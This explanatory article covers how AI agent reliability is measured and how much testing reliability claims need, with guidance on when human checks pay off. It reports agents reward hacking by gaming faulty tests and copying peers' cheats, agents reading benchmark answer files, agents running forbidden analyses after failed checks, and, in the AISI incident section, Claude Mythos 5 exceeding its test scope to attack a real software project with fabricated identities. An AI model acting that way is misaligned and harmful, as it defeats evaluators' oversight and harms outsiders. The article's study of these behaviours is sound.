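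Most agents got almost full marks for coping with faults and new formats. But the fault test may be too easy. The software starts a fault on 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery. Only about 2% of calls would return an error to the agent. The researchers also say that their format changes cover a small part of what happens in real use, where whole databases move and tools get new versions.

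Rewording caused more problems, especially on GAIA, where a misread question can send the agent on a completely different web search. In an airline task, the agent can misread a request and still take one of the few valid actions.

### Did reliability really lag behind?

The overall reliability score averages the scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy climbed steadily while overall reliability rose only a little. Accuracy on the tracker ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87.

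The final version of the study added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini models, the latest of them from May 2026. According to Princeton, all four noticeably improved accuracy, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced. The team also closed some loopholes that had let agents read GAIA's answers in a file on the test computer or find copies online. The tracker has no results yet for models released since.

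The comparison between accuracy and reliability is weaker than it looks, because the two scores can't move equally far. Robustness scores started close to their maximum. Predictability counts towards the total through the Brier score:

Brier score = 1 − average of (*c* − *y*)²

Here *c* is the agent's stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that always reports a confidence of 0.5 scores 0.75, whatever its accuracy. Nine of the 15 agents scored lower, so they would have scored higher by always reporting 0.5.

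The overall reliability score is also related to accuracy. The six most accurate agents on the tracker have the six highest reliability scores. If an agent always states its average success rate as its confidence, its Brier score rises from 0.75 at 50% accuracy to 0.91 at 90%, even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail.

An outside reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of new research, raises the related objection that the total counts the same quality twice if consistent agents also tend to be well calibrated. The reviewer also objects to equal weights, since a bank would care more about whether an agent breaks rules than about how much its computing costs vary. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can choose their own weights and should look at the metrics that matter to them.

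The most accurate agent on the tracker has the third-highest overall reliability, at 0.85, and the best scores on both safety metrics. But its discrimination is 0.54, and guessing would give 0.5, so its confidence is almost no help in identifying which of its answers are wrong. This is a problem for a firm that plans to check only the doubtful results, though not for one that checks them all.

The researchers also point out that reliability may still be improving quickly, even if it is improving more slowly than accuracy. If the trend in their preprint continued in a straight line, agents would be fully reliable within three years. They don't expect that, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

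### Knowing which jobs will fail

Predictability matters because it can reduce the amount of checking. After each run, the researchers ask the agent how confident it is, from 0 to 100. To measure calibration, they sort the tasks into ten groups by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration = 1 − sum over groups of (share of tasks in the group) × |success rate − average confidence|

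If an agent claims 90% confidence on every task and succeeds on 55%, the gap is 35 points and its calibration is 0.65.

Discrimination is AUROC again, this time calculated from the agent's own confidence:

discrimination = pairs in which the success had higher confidence / all pairs of one success and one failure

Princeton's *Methodology* page adds that a tie counts as half a pair.

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of 1,000 jobs correctly, and a manager wants no more than 2% of the unchecked results to be wrong. Agent A reports 80% confidence in every job. It is perfectly calibrated, but its discrimination is only 0.5 because identical scores can't separate correct results from wrong ones. About a fifth of any batch will be wrong, so the manager has to check everything.

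Agent B also fails 200 jobs, but it flags 180 of them as doubtful, along with 80 jobs that it got right. Of the 740 jobs without a flag, 20 are wrong, and this error rate of 2.7% is slightly too high. The manager then lowers the level of doubt that triggers a flag. Agent B now flags 190 of its failures and 200 of its successes, which leaves 610 jobs with ten errors, or 1.6%. The manager can let those 610 jobs through and have staff check the other 390.

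The limit could instead apply to all 1,000 jobs, which would allow 20 errors, assuming staff correct every error in the work they check. The manager could then leave 100 jobs unchecked with agent A and 740 with agent B. Under either rule, the warnings save a great deal of staff time, even though both agents have the same success rate.

The best discrimination score on the tracker is 0.75, well below agent B's, which would be just over 0.9. An agent with that best score and 80% accuracy could do only about 30 of the 1,000 jobs unchecked under the first rule, assuming its confidence followed a bell curve for successes and another of the same width for failures.

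Calibration has clearly improved in recent models, especially Claude models, while discrimination on GAIA has stagnated or worsened. On τ-bench, discrimination has generally improved, but for most models, picking the most confident answers still worked no better than picking at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. An agent with poor discrimination may estimate its overall success rate fairly well and still give no useful warning about a particular task.

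The PREreview reviewer doubts that anyone should rely on a model's stated confidence, since the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues chose this method because ordinary users of commercial models can't inspect their internals, and because using a second model to judge each run adds cost and delay. Timing also limits the method, because an agent that expresses doubt after paying a refund helps only if the shop can hold the payment until someone reviews it.

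### Are easy tasks safe?

If a manager can't trust an agent's confidence, giving it only easy jobs may not be a safe alternative. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested several generations of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models on questions of varying difficulty. The models did better on questions that people find easy, but they still got some of them wrong. The researchers found no range of difficulty in which users could count on the models to be free of errors, or on human checkers to notice the errors. The newer models were also less likely than the older ones to decline to answer, and gave more wrong answers instead.

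Those models answered single questions, and today's models are much more accurate. But later results don't establish an error-free range for agents, because both METR and Khanal et al. saw occasional failures on very short tasks.

Agents may well have some tasks that they almost never fail, such as the Thinkingbox tasks that Claude Opus 5 solved on every run. But Li and colleagues found those tasks by running the agent, and a manager couldn't have picked them out by how easy they looked. Easy tasks also don't protect an agent from changes in its surroundings. On GAIA, agents that handled tool faults and new formats badly on hard questions tended to handle them badly on easy ones too.

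### Seeing the problem and carrying on

An agent that discovers a problem partway through a task can stop and explain why, leaving the decision to a person. In DMAIC-Bench, a test of industrial data analysis, agents seldom stopped or changed course when they should have.

In most of these failures, the agent had the information it needed. Peng and colleagues examined 272 of these decisions in which the agent had correctly calculated and reported the relevant check. The agents acted properly on the result in only 71. In 174 of the other 201 cases, the record of the run shows the failed check followed by the forbidden analysis.

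The scoring is strict: an agent fails if it runs the forbidden calculation, even if it leaves the result out of its report. To see how often a reader would be misled, Peng and colleagues had quality-control experts review reports from 11 of the 13 agents, including 40 cases where the agent should have stopped or changed course. The experts estimated that the reports acted on invalid evidence 47% of the time, with an interval from 31% to 61%. By their standard, agents handled half of these decisions correctly, compared with 17% under the strict rule. The experts' figure is more relevant to someone who only reads the final report, but the strict figure is more useful when an agent takes real actions, because leaving a payment out of a report doesn't undo it.

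Permission to stop helped GPT-6 Astra a lot, but the other 12 agents still got fewer than half of these decisions right. It had little effect on DeepSeek V4 Pro. In a follow-up test, Peng and colleagues instead gave that model the rules for when each analysis is valid. It then made the right decision in 44% of the cases where it should have stopped or changed course, a gain of 25 percentage points, and correctly continued about as often as before. With the same rules, GPT-6 Astra correctly continued 42 percentage points less often, though the interval is wide, from 14 to 65 points.

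Agents did much better on a smaller set of genetics tasks. Three OpenAI models correctly stopped in 62 of 72 cases when the instructions set out the checks and what a failed check meant. When the instructions gave only the numerical limits, correct stops on first attempts fell from 20 to 17 out of 24. These tasks also differed from the industrial ones in subject and structure, so the better results can't all be due to the instructions. But a company could reasonably write down what should happen after a failed check, then test whether its agent stops and carries on when it should.

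Software can also enforce some stops. In some DMAIC-Bench tasks, a separate program withholds the next batch of data until the agent declares that a check has passed. Withholding data doesn't help when the agent already has what it needs for the forbidden step, as it did in most of the tasks that required it to stop or change course.

### Agents in company

An agent's conditions also include the other agents it works with. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments to see whether agents pick up cheating from one another. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code that produced the answer the faulty test expected, which their instructions forbade.

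When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed each member's code from the previous round and marked it as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The model and the rule against cheating were the same throughout.

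Agents may cheat because they treat acceptance as permission. When the instructions merely said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file cheated. Agents may also copy a cheat because it shows them how to pass a test that honest code can't pass. This would explain why rejection gave limited protection. A second model reviewed the code and approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw those cheats went on to cheat. A team that catches a cheat should therefore also remove it from what other agents can read.

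Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of them did, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%, so starting a new conversation removed most of the effect.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents also limited cheating in the networks, to 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Warnings worked much less well once the system had accepted a cheat, and 82% of agents then still cheated after a warning.

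These experiments show that a low rate of cheating in isolated tests may not hold in a team, but they don't show how often this happens in real work. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task had a fault that invited cheating. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the set-up. A firm that plans to use agents in a team should test them together.

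### How bad the failures are

In the Princeton study, GPT-4o reads each run and rates any broken rule as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The safety score combines how often violations happen with how bad they are:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity weight of those violations)

Recent models broke fewer rules than older ones, and the most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. However, a high-severity violation carries only four times the weight of a low-severity one. An agent that commits a high-severity violation on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a low-severity one on 4%. Few firms would consider the two equally safe if the first were deleting customer databases. The PREreview reviewer adds that nobody has fully established how reliably the model judges harm.

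An incident in July 2026 involved failures that a success rate would not measure. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a security test in which agents had to find protected data on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, leaving internet access on and switching off the developers' misuse filters to see the most the models could do. In ten runs, agents acted against real people and organisations on the live internet. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

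The success rate on such a test is the share of runs in which the agent finds the data. A run in which the agent attacks a stranger's project still counts as a success if it finds the data, and as an ordinary failure if it doesn't. A compliance score would distinguish these runs from those in which the agent stayed within the intended scope. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond that scope in nine of its 43 runs, which would give it a compliance score of about 0.79.

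The conditions were unusual in that the instructions did not tell the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a set-up mistake led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within its limits. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in some runs where it had what it needed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when the researchers asked it directly, that attacking would harm real people.

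An agent's answers about which actions would be wrong are therefore poor evidence of how it will act. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and begun introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run.

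## How much testing a reliability claim needs

An agent that gets one refund in 20 wrong still has about an 8% chance of getting through 50 test runs without a mistake. A clean record can therefore only put an upper limit on how often the agent is likely to fail. That limit depends on the number of runs, how much the tasks differ from one another, and whether the grader marks the runs correctly.

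### The rule of three

Suppose an agent has the same chance of failure, *f*, on every run, and one run doesn't affect the next. Its chance of completing *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Evaluators usually want 95% confidence, so they rule out any failure rate that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 0.05

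Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is close to −*f*, so

*f* ≈ 3 / *n*

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that completes a set of runs without a failure could still have a failure rate as high as 3 divided by the number of runs. It therefore takes about 300 clean runs to show a success rate of at least 99%. Each additional nine, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, takes ten times as many runs, and every failure increases the number needed. The table gives the exact numbers at 95% confidence.

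| Success rate to show | Runs with no failures | Runs with one failure | Runs with two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

Testers have to choose how many failures to allow before they start testing. An agent with a success rate of exactly 99% has a 5% chance of passing the 299-run test, which allows no failures. If the testers respond to a single failure by switching to the 473-run test, which allows one, and continuing the same series of runs, the agent's overall chance of passing rises to 7.6%.

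Good agents can also fail this test. An agent that succeeds 99.5% of the time has half the permitted failure rate, yet it would complete 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. Even an agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time would fail the test about one time in four.

### Why 600 runs can count as 120

Evaluators rarely have 600 different tasks. More often they have 100 and run each one six times. But an agent that has solved a task once will probably solve it again, so the second run adds less information than a run on a new task would. A standard formula from survey statistics converts such a test into an equivalent number of independent runs:

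effective runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the total number of runs, *m* is the number of runs per task and *ρ* (rho) is the correlation between two runs of the same task. The correlation is 1 if the two runs always end the same way and 0 if they agree no more often than runs of different tasks. With six runs per task and a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 5 × 0.8 = 5, so 600 runs give about as much information as 120 independent runs. If none of the 600 fails, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the failure rate near 2.5%, compared with 0.5% for 600 independent runs.

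The figure of 0.8 is a reasonable assumption. GPT-5 had mixed results on only a third of the tasks near its time horizon. If the number of successes on those tasks was spread evenly from one to five, the correlation was about 0.7. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), an agent based on one of OpenAI's Astra models attempted 50 desktop tasks five times each. It solved 42 on every run, two on four runs and six on none. Those results imply a correlation of about 0.93, so the 250 runs provide about as much information as 53 independent runs.

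Repeating the same tasks soon stops helping. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.8, repeating 100 tasks any number of times can't provide more information than 125 independent runs. Running 600 different tasks once each would provide as much information as 600 independent runs.

The kind of testing needed depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, guidance published in February 2026 by NIST, the US government's standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is an agent's success rate on the fixed set of tasks in the test, and generalized accuracy is its success rate on the wider population of similar tasks. Repeated runs of the same tasks are good evidence of benchmark accuracy, and they are the right evidence for an agent that does one job over and over, such as a weekly payroll.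 A firm that expects new jobs every day needs to know generalized accuracy, so it should spend its testing budget on new tasks.

### Error bars

The usual error bar on a success rate *s* from *n* runs is 1.96 standard errors on either side, where

standard error = √(*s* × (1 − *s*) / *n*)

This formula treats every run as independent. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommended the clustered standard error, a correction that social scientists already used. It adds a term for results in the same group that are high or low together, such as several questions about one passage of text. For repeated runs, Miller averages the runs of each task, then treats the averages as the data. If the agent in the 600-run example succeeds 80% of the time, the ordinary formula gives an interval of about 3 percentage points either side, and the clustered one gives about 7.

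Miller calculated ordinary and clustered standard errors for real models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was three times the ordinary one, so the test was only as precise as one with about 1,000 unrelated questions. On another reading test, with fewer questions per passage, the two errors differed by only 10%.

Agents were still scored on single runs in 2026, and several studies measured how much those scores vary between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three coding models in two scaffolds and at two randomness settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 runs. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so an apparent improvement of two or three points may be luck.

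One agent's score ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% across runs, even when its model always chose the most likely token. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies.

Variation between runs matters most when agents' scores are close. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up existing programs, ran each of eight agents three times. The standard deviation of an agent's score ranged from 0.6 to 3.9 points, but the same agents came first, second and last in every round.

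An agent's overall score can also stay steady while its results on individual tasks vary. *AgentLens* (2026) reports five runs of one coding agent on the same 32 scenarios. The overall score hardly moved, with a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Half the scenarios passed on some runs and failed on others, but these differences mostly cancelled out in the overall score.

Rerunning the whole suite shows how much an agent's score varies from run to run, but not how much it depends on which tasks the designers happened to include. One of Bjarnason and colleagues' agents averaged 63.5% over ten runs of the suite, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Based on that variation alone, a single score would be accurate to about 2 points either way, but it is accurate only to about 4 points as an estimate of how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind.

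### Small suites and hierarchical models

The ordinary formula fails for an agent with a perfect record, because when *s* is 100%, 1 − *s* is zero and so is the error bar. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn against using the formula, which relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), with fewer than a few hundred data points. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true success rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. The clustered version was also unreliable with small samples.

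They recommend the Wilson interval, which is designed for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which starts from a range of possible success rates and updates it with the results. Both are easy to calculate. If an agent passes 20 tasks out of 20, the ordinary interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the lower end of either recommended interval is about 84%.

Suites with few tasks and many repeats call for a hierarchical model, a statistical model that estimates each task's success rate and, at the same time, how much those rates vary across tasks. Nguyen and Fithian used one for METR's results. Their model accounts for correlation between runs, so it gives less weight to many repeats of one task than to the same number of runs on different tasks.

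NIST demonstrated a similar method on results from 22 language models and three sets of questions. When the method's assumptions fit the data, it gave narrower intervals than simple averages. It also separated differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on both a set of simple table problems and a set of logical argument problems, but the table problems differed more from one another and the models answered each one more consistently.

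These models typically assume that task difficulties follow a bell curve, which is a weakness when the claim is 99% reliability. Whether an agent reaches 99% depends on the rare, very hard tasks at the edge of the curve, and a test suite with two or fewer failures provides almost no information about whether the curve has the right shape there.

### Broken tasks and the 99% horizon

METR does not publish 99% time horizons, and extrapolating one gives widely different results depending on the curve used. METR estimates that measuring one directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length, the same number that the rule of three gives. Its early 2026 suite had 228 tasks in total. METR's task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000, so if each band covered a fourfold range, covering them all would take seven bands and about 2,100 tasks.

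The tasks have to be diverse because a suite of similar tasks could leave out the kind the agent fails at. Many would also have to be very short, and METR finds it harder to design such tasks and to measure how long people take on them.

Even 2,100 tasks would not be enough if some were broken. Let *b* be the share of tasks that no correct solution can pass, and *s* the agent's true success rate on the rest:

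measured success = (1 − *b*) × *s*

If 2% of the tasks are broken, a perfect agent scores 98%, and an agent that succeeds on 99% of the working tasks scores 97%. Neither reaches 99%, so METR would have to report a 99% horizon of zero for every model. Adding more tasks of the same quality doesn't fix this. A random set of 300 would contain about six broken tasks, and a perfect agent would have a 1 in 430 chance of passing all 300.

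METR wants grading errors far below 1%. Even if one task in 1,000 were broken, a perfect agent would have about a one-in-four chance of failing at least one task in a 300-task test. OpenAI's audit estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, so public benchmarks fall far short of this standard.

Lenient graders cause the opposite error. If a grader catches only half of an agent's failures, the limit from the rule of three doubles, and 300 clean runs support a success rate of at least 98%, not 99%. In METR's study of code review, maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed the tests. With such a grader, a clean record of any length is weak evidence that people would accept the work.

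### The limits of testing

Testers cannot keep multiplying the number of runs by ten, as two 1993 papers argued about the software in aircraft and nuclear plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once every ten billion hours. Engineers who tested one copy until it failed would wait about 1.1 million years, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

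Fixing faults as they appear doesn't avoid the problem, because the remaining faults show up more and more rarely. Butler and Finelli extrapolated how quickly six programs from an earlier experiment had improved. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

They allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system acts once a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to 16 months. Some agents are a little like this, since a shop can run thousands of simulated refunds at once, which makes 3,000 runs practical, and perhaps 30,000. Demonstrating a failure rate of one in a billion would still take three billion runs without a failure, and a grader that judged every run correctly.

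Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a system with a clean record is likely to stay clean. For an observer who knows nothing else about it, they derived

chance of no failure in the next *u* hours = *t* / (*t* + *u*)

where *t* is the number of hours it has already run without failing. The odds of getting through another period as long as the first are therefore even. The same reasoning works for runs. A shop that handles 300 refunds a day and has seen 300 clean test runs has about an even chance of a first day without a mistake, and only a 10% chance of nine such days in a row.

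The highest reliability that anyone can prove depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone can pay for. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that their earlier paper had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, as readers often believed. By then, cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test set-up and the grader could be trusted. An evaluator who can pay for 3,000 agent runs has the same problem if 2% of the tasks in the suite are broken.

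### Evidence from outside the test

Evaluators usually know something about a system before they test it, and that knowledge can reduce the amount of testing. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed a cautious way of counting it. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets its design goal. The calculation then assumes the least favorable possibilities consistent with that belief. For a system with no failures in testing, their result is approximately

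clean runs needed = ln(19 × (1 − *θ*) / *θ*) / (*f* − *g*)

where *θ* (theta) is the prior confidence, *g* is the failure rate the designers aimed for and *f* is the rate the assessor wants to rule out. The 19 comes from the odds of 19 to 1 that correspond to 95% confidence.

Suppose a refund agent's designers aimed for one failure in 10,000 runs, and the shop wants to show that the agent fails less than once in 100. If the shop is 90% confident before testing that the agent meets the design goal, about 75 runs without a failure are enough. At 50% confidence it needs about 300, and at 10% about 520, because strong doubts count against the agent under this method.

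The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simple safety systems that engineers can check by conventional means. For example, the shop's payment software might block any refund above $100, whatever the agent requests. This would justify confidence that the agent won't make a huge payment, but not that it will pay the right customer.

In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini found that other arguments based on a system's design help less than people expect. If all we know about a development method is that it has succeeded ten times out of ten, it still has about a one-in-twelve chance of failing next time. Separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using two gives less protection than it would if their failures were independent. A mathematical proof covers a formal description of the system, which may not match the real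 world. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) adds that claims from expensive analyses that accidents are extremely improbable have often turned out to be wrong.

A record of real use avoids some of these problems because it comes from real conditions. But developers keep changing their systems, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Zhao and colleagues calculated how much more testing a new version needs. In their example, a self-driving car has completed 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support a claim about its safety. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. At 99% certainty it needs another 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it needs 170 million, more than twice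 the original test. It can need more than the original because the assessor had strong reasons to trust the old version's design, and 80% certainty that the new version is no worse is a weaker substitute for those reasons. Firms that replace the model inside an agent every few months face the same problem.

Records also have to show how the agent failed. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a safety monitor that can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They showed that logs that record only "failure" can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when the assessor tries to be careful. A shop should likewise record whether its agent refused a valid refund or paid an invalid one.

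### 275 million miles

In 2016, RAND, an American research organisation, estimated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they were as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in America. By the rule of three, the cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show at 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. Measuring their death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to drive that far.

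One engineer in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, accepted this arithmetic but asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover the same distance in 14 years. The smaller figure, 275 million miles, also depends on prior evidence. By Zhao and colleagues' method, an assessor who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than people needs 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

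Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless cars, has now driven about as far as RAND required, with more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Over those miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to a company analysis reported in Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026).

This is strong evidence about injuries but weaker evidence about deaths. At the American average for 2013, 270 million miles of human driving would produce about 200 reported injuries, enough for a large reduction to stand out. RAND's figure of 275 million miles assumes no deaths, and a single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million. Waymo has also changed its software over the years in which it collected its miles.

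The average also doesn't describe every kind of road. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure. According to the same Fortune report, one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

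The good record and the freeway failures are compatible. If closures of this kind made up one mile in 10,000, 270 million miles would include only 27,000 miles of them. Even a perfect record over that distance could rule out only failure rates higher than one every 9,000 miles. The cars are also not independent trials, just as repeated runs of one task are not. They share software, so when one misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it too.

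A shop can make the same mistake with a much smaller test. If disputes over linked bookings are 1% of its refund requests, a random sample of 300 requests will include about three. An agent that fails 63% of these disputes still has a 5% chance of getting all three right. To show that an agent gets 99% of them right, the shop would need to test it on about 300 different disputes over linked bookings.

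## How reliable is reliable enough for autonomy

A shop whose agent gets 99% of disputes over linked bookings right still has to decide whether that is enough. Researchers have suggested different minimums. METR thinks 98% or more is necessary for some tasks where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. Princeton University's *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a letter to US officials from Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, estimates that agents working alone in critical infrastructure will need 99.9% to 99.999%. The right minimum depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how easily someone could catch it.

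### When a check stops paying for itself

Suppose an agent succeeds at a share *s* of its jobs. Checking one result costs *C*, the check catches a share *d* of the failures, and each failure that gets through costs *L*. The average cost per job is then:

without a check: (1 − *s*) × *L*

with a check: *C* + (1 − *s*) × (1 − *d*) × *L*

The check saves (1 − *s*) × *d* × *L* on average, so skipping it pays only if that saving is less than *C*. Rearranging gives the threshold:

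*s* > 1 − *C* / (*d* × *L*)

Suppose a clerk's check costs $50 and catches 90% of mistakes, and an uncaught mistake costs $5,000. Checking a failed job then saves $4,500 on average, so the check pays for itself if at least one job in 90 fails, and the agent needs a success rate above 98.9% to work unchecked. If a mistake costs $500, the threshold is 88.9%. The shop should let an agent with a 95% success rate work alone when a mistake costs $500 and check its work when a mistake costs $5,000. With the same clerk, Princeton's range of 99.9% to 99.999% would suit mistakes that cost between about $56,000 and $5.6 million.

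The formula assumes the shop knows the agent's success rate, but the shop can only estimate it. A cautious manager would compare the threshold with the lowest rate consistent with the test results. At 95% confidence, showing a success rate of at least 98.9% takes about 270 runs without a failure, and showing at least 88.9% takes 26.

The formula also assumes that the check never rejects good work and that repairing a caught failure costs nothing. If a repair costs *R*, the check saves only *L* − *R* per caught failure, so *L* − *R* replaces *L* in the formula. With a $200 repair, the two thresholds become 98.8% and 81.5%. The repair cost hardly matters when mistakes are expensive, but it makes checking much less worthwhile when they are cheap.

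The value of *d* is easy to overestimate. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before it acted. At one point the researchers replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

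The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was promoting the automatic checker. But Anthropic's customers also approve 97% of such requests in real use. They reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting, which suggests that people consider a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones.

Adding a person to the automatic checker would have helped very little. The checker missed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused six of those, so together they would have caught 89.6%. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, points out that the checker alone lets 11% through. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

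If the shop's $50 check caught only 13.6% of mistakes, the threshold for $5,000 jobs would fall from 98.9% to 92.6%. It would fall because the check would be a poor use of $50, not because the agent would be any safer, so the shop should look for a better check before it considers dropping the one it has.

### How longer tasks change the calculation

Longer tasks usually take longer to check. A clerk can compare a refund with an order in a minute, while an expert may need a day to go through a week's research. The expert is also more likely to miss a mistake, because it may lie in the method rather than the report, as in GPT-6 Astra's flawed experiment for Epoch AI. Mistakes in longer tasks also tend to do more damage, since people may build on a wrong result for weeks.

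These changes can raise or lower the threshold. For example, a short job with *C* = $10, *d* = 0.9 and *L* = $500 would have a threshold of 97.8%, while a week-long job with *C* = $1,000, *d* = 0.5 and *L* = $20,000 would have a threshold of 90%. The week-long job's threshold is lower only because the check is more expensive and less reliable.

A manager also has to consider not using the agent, because the formula only determines when to stop checking an agent that is worth using. The week-long job has a lower threshold, but it may still not be worth delegating. If the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the average loss per job is $6,000 without a check and $4,000 with one, including the expert's fee. If a person could do the work for $3,000 without mistakes, the agent shouldn't get the job.

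Longer time horizons may also save less labour than they seem to. METR argues that doubling an agent's horizon doesn't double how much work it automates. Even if people have to step in half as often, the remaining failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Where the work allows it, a manager can reduce *C* and raise *d* by splitting a long task into pieces that are easy to check.

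### Losses that don't average out

An average *L* can hide the failures that matter most. If 99 failures in 100 cost $50 each and the other costs $500,000, the average is about $5,050. A check that catches all the small failures but misses the large one catches 99% of the failures and prevents only about 1% of the losses. The *d* in the formula therefore has to be the share of losses that the check prevents.

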